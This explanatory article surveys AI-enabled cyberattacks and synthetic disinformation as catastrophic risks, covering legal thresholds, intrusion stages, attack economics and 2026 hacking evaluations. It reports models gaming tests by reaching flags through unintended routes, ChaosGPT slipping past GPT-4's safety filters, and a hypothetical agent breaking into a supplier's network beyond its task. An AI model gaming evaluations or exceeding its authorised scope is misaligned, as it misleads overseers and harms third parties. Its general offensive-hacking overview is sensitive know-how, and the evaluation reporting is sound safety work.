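# AI-enabled cyberattacks and synthetic political disinformation as routes to catastrophe

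## What are the two threats, and when is harm catastrophic?

AI-enabled cyberattacks and synthetic political disinformation are two ways people can use artificial intelligence (AI) against a society. A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or device, usually to steal, spy, extort or sabotage. Synthetic political disinformation consists of images, recordings and text that people make with AI to mislead a public about its politics, often to set one part of that public against another. Criminals and governments were breaking into computers decades ago, and people were forging letters and doctoring photographs long before that. AI can now do much of the work that used to take skilled people many hours, and can repeat it at little extra cost. People disagree about whether this could end in catastrophe, and also about what counts as one.

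### The basic terms

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that an attacker had used its AI to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey guided by over 100 experts, cites the case as evidence that partly autonomous attacks were happening outside the laboratory (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

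Many intrusions start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets a person do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so an old vulnerability can stay useful to attackers for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when someone found or first used it. The name refers to the number of days the software's maker has had to fix it.

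An AI agent is a model that plans and takes actions with software tools over many steps, while a simple chatbot only answers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and modify. Most leading companies keep their best models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Companies can't monitor or cut off users of an open-weight model in this way. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

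The second threat is political disinformation that uses synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media that falsely depicts a person or event. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky responded with his own video the same day.

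That video was disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent, as when a voter shares a fake in good faith. Deepfakes and disinformation overlap only partly. A deepfake in a comedy programme isn't meant to deceive, and a genuine photograph given a false caption to mislead people is disinformation that involves no AI. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to change what a public believes or does. It may use deepfakes, genuine but stolen documents, networks of false accounts, or all of these.

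### Where the pairing comes from

Separate groups of specialists used to study hacking and political deception. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential attempt to treat them together. The report, which had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, divided the dangers into digital security (cyberattacks), physical security (attacks with drones, robots and other machines) and political security (surveillance, persuasion and deception).

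Brundage and colleagues treated such different threats together for an economic reason. Attackers usually have to choose between scale and effect. A crude fraudulent email can go to a million people but fools very few of them. A spear-phishing message, tailored to one recipient's job and contacts, works far more often but takes hours of skilled labour. If a machine can do the research and the writing, attackers have to sacrifice less of one to get the other. The same reasoning applies to propaganda, where tailoring a message to every reader has until recently cost too much. They therefore expected AI to widen existing threats by bringing in more attackers and more targets, and to create some new ones.

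They also saw that the digital and political domains overlap, and gave the hacking of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign as their example. That break-in supplied the material for a political disruption. The Zelensky video also depended on a break-in, which was used to distribute it.

Malicious use can fall far short of catastrophe, however. Brundage and colleagues used "malicious" for any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", which would include defrauding a single pensioner. They also excluded indirect effects, and so most of the ways a fake or a hack might lead to far greater harm.

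*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes those effects. It groups the risks by source: malicious use, competition between companies or states, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Disinformation appears under malicious use. Cyberwarfare appears under competition, in the part on the military arms race, because Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about how rival states might use it against each other. They ask what could go wrong and illustrate the answers with invented stories. This is a reasonable way to begin managing a risk, but it doesn't show how likely any of the stories is, and they acknowledge that some are likelier than others.

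### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Both threats involve deliberate misuse, which distinguishes them from accidents and from AI systems that act against their users' wishes. If an AI model writes a faulty software update that shuts down a payment network, the result may look like a cyberattack, but there is no attacker. Similarly, a chatbot that invents the date of an election produces misinformation, but nobody intended to deceive voters. Researchers call a system's tendency to act against human intentions misalignment. For example, a company might set an agent to test the company's network for weaknesses, and the agent might then break into a supplier's network, which no human wanted. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use.

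Misuse, loss of control and accidents can overlap. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got round the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues report that ChaosGPT, as the project was known, compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but could not hack or plan over long periods. The case is best treated as misuse because a person chose the harmful goal, even though the agent chose the steps. A more capable agent, however, might do things that even its malicious owner had not wanted. A deliberate malware attack can likewise spread well beyond its intended target and harm others by accident.

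Checking customers' identities and monitoring for abuse may stop someone who intends harm, but these measures do little about a system that fails when its user means no harm. For such failures, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends clearer accountability and analysis of past failures.

### How much harm is catastrophic?

The most exact threshold is a legal one, and it is low. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. (A frontier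 model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) In that incident the model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
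- evaded the control of its developer or user.

For the two threats, these conditions matter more than the numbers. Disinformation is not on the list, so a deepfake that set off a riot with several hundred deaths would ordinarily fall outside the definition, unless someone had lost control of the model. A cyberattack is on the list only if no person meaningfully supervised it. In the November 2025 case, the attacker kept people at the critical decision points, so a similar attack on a hospital network might not qualify, regardless of how many patients died.

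The threshold of 50 people came out of legislative bargaining and has no scientific basis. It was more than 100 people in an earlier California Assembly committee analysis and had fallen to 50 by an Assembly analysis in September 2025. A low threshold suits the Act, which sets what the developers of the largest models must assess, publish and report, because a duty to report that began at a million deaths would be of little use.

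Writers on global risk use a much higher threshold. Chin applies the word to very large harms, such as the deaths of several million people or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". No cyberattack or piece of disinformation so far has met the first criterion. Political disinformation could in principle meet the second without killing anyone, but that criterion has no numerical threshold. Two people who accept Chin's wording could therefore disagree about whether the same event qualifies and have no numerical test to settle it.

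Whether a cyberattack counts as catastrophic depends partly on how the threshold weighs lives against money. Cyberattacks have so far caused large financial losses but killed few people, so they are most likely to qualify on financial loss. California's threshold treats one casualty as equivalent to $20 million, while a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would treat one death as equivalent to $100,000. Moving from California's threshold to the higher one multiplies the number of casualties by 20,000 but the financial loss by only 100. NotPetya, the 2017 malware outbreak whose cost a White House estimate put at about $10 billion, caused ten times the loss in California's threshold and a tenth of the loss in the higher one.

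The most severe harms are existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the most obvious example, and Hendrycks and colleagues also include a permanent dystopia. Propaganda could conceivably help produce a dystopia of this kind, in which a lasting tyranny controls what its subjects believe. Extinction is a stricter test, because a long blackout would leave survivors and disinformation kills only through the people who act on it. The case that either threat could cause extinction therefore rests almost entirely on what other events it might trigger.

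Institutions have not agreed on which threats to count as catastrophic. Chin observes that people do not typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic, but cites one author who considers cyberwarfare underrated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes advanced cyber threats in its area of consensus, along with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI behaviour, but does not include manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. A developer that followed only the industry consensus would test its models for hacking but would not have to test them for persuasion.

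### Cause, trigger and slow damage

A threshold defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not how the harm comes about. Either threat could cause mass harm directly, trigger or enable some other cause, or slowly weaken a society's defences. Each of these routes requires different evidence, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

A direct cause kills or destroys by itself, as a pathogen or a nuclear weapon does. A cyberattack can do this if it reaches an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an intruder might overheat components or lock valves until pressure builds up to an explosion, and they suggest that AI-enhanced attacks could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure. Their historical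 example is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left over 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. It proves that the mechanism exists, but not that an attack could harm people on anything close to that scale. Disinformation hardly works as a direct cause, because its harm always depends on somebody's decision. The closest case is false medical advice that leads people to poison themselves.

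A trigger sets off a larger event for which the conditions already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could help attackers hide their identity, leading a country whose power grid has failed to retaliate against the wrong state. A deepfake of a president announcing a strike might have a similar effect during a crisis. An enabler makes another cause of harm easier to bring about. For example, a thief who steals a dangerous AI model from a careless developer kills nobody by doing so, but may give someone else the means to kill. In all these cases the deaths come from the war or the weapon, so it is hard to decide how many to attribute to the cyberattack or the deepfake. A sensible test is whether they would have happened without it, since two armies that were already advancing would probably have fought anyway.

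Chin's scheme is similar to this one. It separates first-order effects from second-order effects, which are the unintended consequences of the first. But a trigger can be intended, since someone may forge a video in order to start a war. Chin also classes cyber offence as first-order while listing increased international conflict among its possible consequences, which suggests that a single threat will seldom fit only one category.

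Slow damage has no decisive event. Many small, bearable harms use up what a society would need in an emergency, such as trust in election results, belief in official warnings, or the money and staff of hospitals that keep having to rebuild their computers. Chin describes a similar process in the gradual loss of control over AI, where lesser disruptions weaken resilience until a critical event brings on the catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people who no longer know whom to believe will retreat into ideological enclaves and lose the ability to solve common problems. SB 53 does not cover such harm because it counts only what arises from a single incident. The harm is also difficult to measure, since public trust can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher would have to show that trust had fallen, that synthetic media had lowered it, and that the lower trust had made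 a later disaster worse.

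## How does AI help someone break into computer systems?

An attacker must first get into someone else's computers, whether the goal is to black out a city or extort money from a dentist. An intrusion usually has five stages: choosing a target, finding a weakness, gaining entry, moving through the network, and causing the intended effect. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain because defenders can stop the attack by breaking any link.

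AI can help at every stage of an attack, but improving only one stage has a limited effect. Suppose an attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through each of the five stages, and so about a 10 percent chance of getting through them all. If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise to only about 16 percent. Raising the chance at every stage to 80 percent would bring it to about 33 percent.

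In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research victims, look for flaws, deceive staff, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast more frequent and more effective attacks of familiar kinds, rather than wholly new ones.

### Choosing a target and finding a weakness

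An attacker begins by collecting what anyone can see: the software an organisation runs on the internet, the names and jobs of its staff, and any of their passwords leaked in earlier thefts. The work is easy but tedious, so a human team follows only the most promising leads. An AI agent can follow them all. The NCSC found in November 2026 that attackers' AI tools search exhaustively, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

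Exhaustive searches also produce many false leads. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models available by the end of January 2026 on simulated networks. Models that could exploit a flaw on a single machine often failed when the network also included machines without flaws, because they got stuck investigating those machines.

The weakness may be a published flaw that the target has not patched, in which case the attacker only has to recognise it and obtain or write an exploit. Finding a new flaw is harder. A model can do this much as a human researcher does, by reading the code, guessing what might go wrong, and testing the guess. For example, one part of a program might reserve space for a 64-character name, while another part copies in whatever the user types. A model that has read both parts might guess that a longer name would overwrite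 something else in memory. It then tests the program with a longer name on a machine the attacker controls. If the program crashes, the guess was probably right, and the error report helps locate the fault. If the program rejects the name, the model looks for the check it missed and tries another guess.

Finding software flaws suits AI because the feedback is automatic. Language models make plausible mistakes, which in most fields a person has to catch. Here a test exposes most of them within seconds, so a model can be wrong nineteen times out of twenty and still be useful. Automatic feedback also helps in training, because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and they can do this on a large scale only if a computer can score them. Programming offers many such tasks, and much of the skill carries over to finding flaws. Older tools called fuzzers used the same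 feedback, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and recording the crashes, but language models make better guesses.

The method works less well for flaws that cause no crash. If a clinic's website lets any patient open another patient's file, the software may be running as its programmer wrote it, and the model has to infer that the owner never wanted this. Even when a flaw does cause a crash, modern systems have protections that make it hard to turn the error into control of the machine. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model solved none of the hardest challenges in a test of finding zero-days in real software and hardware. Some weaknesses also lie in how one organisation has set up its network. The attacker has no copy of that network to practise on, so the feedback has to come from the live system, where each failed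 attempt may leave a trace.

### Gaining entry

Most attackers can break in without finding a new flaw. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing applications, exploited remote services, sent phishing messages, or used other people's valid accounts (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). When AI models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

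Deceiving an employee is often the easiest way to obtain a valid account. A language model can write a spear-phishing message that mentions a real project in the right language and tone, and can respond if the employee replies with a question. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an attacker would need five minutes to generate emails for 112 recipients with a language model.

Voice cloning extends the deception to the telephone. Software copies a person's voice from a recording, such as an interview or a conference talk, and can then read any text in that voice. Some systems can also convert the attacker's speech into the cloned voice during a live call. A caller who sounds like a senior manager might tell the IT help desk that she has lost her phone and needs a new password. An email sent beforehand, complaining about the lost phone, makes the call more believable. If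 the help desk agrees, the attacker gets a working account without exploiting any software flaw, so a patch would not have prevented the attack.

Even a perfect voice clone works only where staff accept a voice as proof of identity. A help desk that calls back on the number in its own records will reach the real manager. A company that requires a physical security key at login makes a stolen password much less useful. Deception is also harder than code to improve by trial and error. An attacker can run a program a thousand times in private, but an employee who becomes suspicious may warn the whole office.

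### Moving through the network and causing the effect

The first computer an attacker reaches rarely holds anything very valuable. Starting from a receptionist's laptop, for example, the attacker has to find more passwords, gain wider permissions and reach the servers that matter. Specialists call this lateral movement. It requires knowledge of many different systems and a plan that can be adapted when a step fails. A model can supply much of the knowledge because its training data includes the manuals for most common software.

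Until recently, planning was the harder part. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a few of the best models broke into the first machine in a chain but stalled when they had to use what they found there to reach the next. Newer models have overcome this in at least one demanding test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

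Staying unnoticed may now be the harder problem. Martin reports that the NCSC found the AI tools used in real attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier. Tests have provided little evidence on this, because AISI's simulated networks have generally had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Liu and colleagues put firewalls in front of three targets, but they report the results inconsistently. They write that no model got past any of the firewalls, while their scores show one success each for three models.

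The remaining steps depend on the attacker's aim. A spy copies documents, and AI can translate and sort more of them than any team of analysts could read. An extortionist may use ransomware to encrypt the victim's files until the victim pays. A saboteur who wants to damage physical equipment has the hardest task, because they need to know how a particular plant works and how its safety systems will respond. A model can help them read the engineering documents, but few attackers have a similar plant on which to test their plan.

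### Uplift and autonomy

AI can contribute to all this in two ways, through uplift and autonomy. Uplift is what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do without it. Autonomy means that an agent runs the operation itself. The agent examines the situation, plans a step, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and plans again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Many attacks fall between the two, including the one Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people still made the critical decisions.

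To measure directly how much AI helps people break into computer systems, researchers would have to compare people working with and without it. Liu and colleagues instead estimated this uplift from hacking puzzles that AI agents solved alone. Their results show which skills a model could provide to a person, but not how well the person would use them.

Novices may gain the most from autonomy. The NCSC judges that AI uplift helps them from a low base, mainly with opportunistic snooping and disruption. A beginner with a chatbot still has to notice when its advice is wrong and decide what to do after a failure. An autonomous agent does both, leaving the beginner to choose the victim and pay for the computing. The main remaining barrier is access to a capable model that will carry out the attack, and that barrier may not last long. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only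 four to seven months, and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Criminal groups already have some skill but are short of skilled workers. AI uplift lets each member do more, and AI autonomy lets one group run many operations at once. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, stressed the danger from AI in the hands of people with enough skill and knowledge. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get round the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools as a service to less able customers.

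States already have experts, so ordinary advice from AI adds little. AI helps them most with rare and difficult work such as discovering zero-days, and in 2025 the NCSC thought that only highly capable states would soon have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Autonomous agents would let states watch and penetrate many more targets with the same staff, but a noisy agent could expose a spying operation that had stayed hidden for years. States don't always need such sophisticated methods, since even state-linked attackers often use flaws for which a patch already exists, as Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

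In 2025 the NCSC considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish unlikely before its forecast period ended in 2027. The AISI result makes that forecast look cautious but does not refute it, because nobody has shown that an agent can do the same against a well-defended organisation whose staff are trying to stop it.

### When does an attack pay?

Most criminals attack for money, so the cost of an attempt determines whom they bother to attack. On average, an attack pays when

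p × V > C

where p is the probability of success, V is the payoff from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. The smallest worthwhile payoff is therefore C divided by p. Suppose that an attempt costs $10,000, mostly in skilled labour, and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The attacker then needs a victim who will yield at least $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200 and the success rate stays the same, the figure falls to $2,000. A dental practice or a prosperous family could pay that, and there are far more of them than there are companies that could pay $100,000.

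AI can make smaller payoffs worthwhile even if it is less capable than the people it replaces. If the $200 attack succeeded only 1 percent of the time, the smallest worthwhile payoff would be $20,000, a fifth of the original figure. The attacker's advantage would disappear only if the success rate fell to 0.2 percent.

The costs in this example are invented, but $200 is plausible. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) put the cost of exploiting a recently published flaw with GPT-4, a model from 2023, at a few dollars a time, and noted that attackers can run many attempts in parallel. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run in the AISI test used about $50 of computing. Neither figure covers the full cost of attacking a company that is defending itself.

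Reducing the work needed to find flaws also changes which software is worth studying. Human researchers who want to make money from a flaw look in products with millions of users, because finding one takes so long. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could find thousands of easier flaws in products with only thousands of users each. Makers of obscure software have had some protection because nobody would spend weeks examining it, and they would lose that protection.

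The formula leaves out much of what follows a successful break-in. The attacker has to negotiate with the victim and then launder the payment to disguise where it came from. If each success takes $5,000 of skilled work to manage and launderers keep 30 percent of the payment, the smallest worthwhile payoff is $150,000 for the expensive attack and $10,000 for the cheap one. That is a drop to a fifteenth, compared with a fiftieth under the simple formula, and the family is probably safe again. If the attacker also counts the risk of arrest as a cost of $300 per attempt, the cheap attack needs a payoff of about $14,300. Attackers whose own governments tolerate them can largely ignore this cost.

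A shortage of skilled people also limits the number of victims, however profitable each one might be. A gang with four negotiators can handle a limited number of victims at a time and will presumably start with the richest. AI may ease this constraint too. Carlini and colleagues describe ransomware that would read the files on each device and base its ransom demand on what it found, work that a criminal would otherwise do by hand. They found that some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but expected the incentive to use them to grow as models became cheaper.

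These obstacles matter much less to an attacker who does not want money. A government that wants to cut off a rival's electricity does not need to negotiate a ransom or launder the proceeds. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors. However, AI can let them pursue goals for which they previously lacked the staff.

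## How well do AI models hack in controlled tests?

Companies and governments test the hacking skills of AI models on computers they control, because few real attackers reveal how much of the work AI did. They give models isolated puzzles, run them on simulated networks called cyber ranges, and estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. Results improved quickly on all three during 2026. By December the best models could take over a simulated company network that security specialists had made hard to attack.

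### Isolated puzzles

Most puzzles follow a format called capture the flag. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to get the flag. Software can check the answer instantly, so testers can easily set hundreds of puzzles and see which skills a model has.

The best models now solve every puzzle in some categories. In Irregular's tests of single skills, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had averaged 94 and 85 percent, respectively. Scores for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, were much lower and barely improved, from 51 percent for Sol to 52 percent for Astra.

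A test cannot measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score, and that score may be misleading. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4 percent on a harder test, ExploitGym. The newer vulnerabilities may be more difficult, but the model's training data may also have included descriptions of the older ones, in which case its perfect score came partly from memorization. The lower scores probably better indicate how it would handle a vulnerability nobody has written about.

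### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a set reliability, such as 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a human expert needs. Time is a more familiar unit than a score on a set of puzzles, since a rise from 60 to 70 percent means little to anyone who doesn't know the puzzles.

To estimate it, researchers time experts on tasks of different lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate. A common choice of curve is

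p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the expert's time, h is the time horizon at 50 percent reliability, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The model would then complete half of the four-hour tasks, a fifth of the 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of the one-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at 50 percent reliability but only one hour at 80 percent, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same reliability. The hours are always the expert's. The model itself may finish much sooner.

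Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used this measure to track progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. By May, AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

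These estimates rest on a narrow set of tasks and depend on how much computing the testers allow, since a model that can work longer can try more ideas. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed both the difficulty of the tasks that models could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to improve. Limits help testers compare models fairly, but a well-funded attacker has no reason to follow them.

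### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine its separate skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where AISI left a vulnerable route for models to find. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The chances of success multiply over these steps, as they do over the five stages of an intrusion. A model that had a 90 percent chance of success at each of the 32 steps, and couldn't retry any of them, would complete the whole attack only about 3 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step it would finish 27 percent of the time, and at 98.4 percent about 60 percent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so they don't need to be this accurate. But the arithmetic helps explain how a modest improvement in the underlying skills can take a model from almost never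 finishing a range to finishing it more often than not.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step hacking test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* instead gives GPT-5.5 three successes, and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had six.

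Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 is still unreliable, so the first success weakened the February finding but didn't overturn it. By then the finding gave little reassurance, because an attacker who can retry freely doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success. Retrying is less attractive against a real company, where a failed attempt may alert the staff.

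### Zero Energy

On AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, AI models achieved the reliability they had previously lacked. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems of accounts and permissions for its corporate, management and research computers. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines against malicious activity.

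Each model started on a machine connected to the network and equipped for security testing, but had no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a password hash (a scrambled form of a password) for the main administrator account.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
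|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on the market only since July. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Even 12 successes in 12 runs do not show that a model always succeeds, since one with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

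The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their scores. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make considerable progress with a good knowledge of standard techniques. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

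The five hours in that headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some news coverage compared them with the five months AISI spent building the range, implying that the model had done months of human work in hours. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI admits it cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

The setup also favoured the models in several ways, including one that was a mistake. AISI meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services directly. AISI compares this to starting with a foothold that an attacker has already won. The result is therefore strong evidence of how well the models move through a network, but much weaker evidence of how well they get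 into one. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because real attackers often get their foothold with a stolen password or a phishing message. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

The absence of defenders matters more. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. The median run would have given an alert security team 15 hours to notice the intrusion. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that the models would often have failed to evade detection, although nobody has yet combined the two tests.

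AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore apply to people who can bypass those safeguards, steal a model, or run an open-weight model of similar ability if one is released, not to ordinary customers. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI added tighter safeguards before launching the model.

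Other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run one. The test took place in November, but the network's software lacked any security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. This may have helped the models, since their goal was to obtain a login secret. That goal was also narrow, as the models did not have to steal documents, stay hidden for weeks or damage anything.

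Zero Energy, the fictional company, had a small network that ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. These differences could help or hinder an attacker. A small network is easier to explore, but it has fewer forgotten servers and outdated programs to exploit, and the company had no real employees to deceive. The models also had no internet access. AISI considers the results a lower bound and believes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve them.

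Irregular and AISI tested different things, so GPT-6 Astra's failure on Irregular's hardest zero-day challenges does not contradict this result. AISI's range required a model to get through one particular network, which it can also do by combining several lesser weaknesses. A company running excellent software could still be breached by this kind of attack.

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. According to 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Haigh thinks the newest models could, and probably would, break into some British companies' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees. Nobody has directly tested this expert judgement, but it is plausible because many companies are less careful than the fictional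 company in Zero Energy.

### Tests on water and power systems

An attacker who wants to stop a pump or cut off electricity has to deal with an industrial control system as well as an office network. AISI tests this with a range called Cooling Tower. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones.

Private companies tested models on similar problems in the autumn of 2026. In *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Jones (2026) describes a September report that found Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers. These are the small, rugged computers that switch machinery on and off at water utilities and in other industries.

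*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) summarises a larger study of ten models, which the security company Frenos published in October. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked it to plan the steps to a particular objective. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2 percent.

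Frenos did not name the models, which makes these differences hard to interpret. Some may have refused to help, while others tried and failed. The study tested only planning, and a plan that looks sound may fail at a real waterworks, where the equipment may be wired differently than the documents show and an operator can close a valve by hand. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject. However, it used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects a better one would have raised their scores.

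A model that makes mistakes on an office network mainly increases its chance of being caught. Industrial equipment, however, can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack on a plant could disrupt an essential service, as Sabin points out. A model may therefore be able to cause a disruption well before it can carry out a precise plan.

### Cheating and recognising the test

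In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way the test was meant to rule out. For example, it might find the flag in a log file that a tester forgot to delete, without exploiting the intended vulnerability. The score then overstates the skill being tested. But cheating can take ingenuity, and an attacker who gets into a system by an unintended route has still got in. Testers have to read the record of what the model did to decide what a success means, and a single run on a range can fill tens of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has released a tool called Transect to help with this work.

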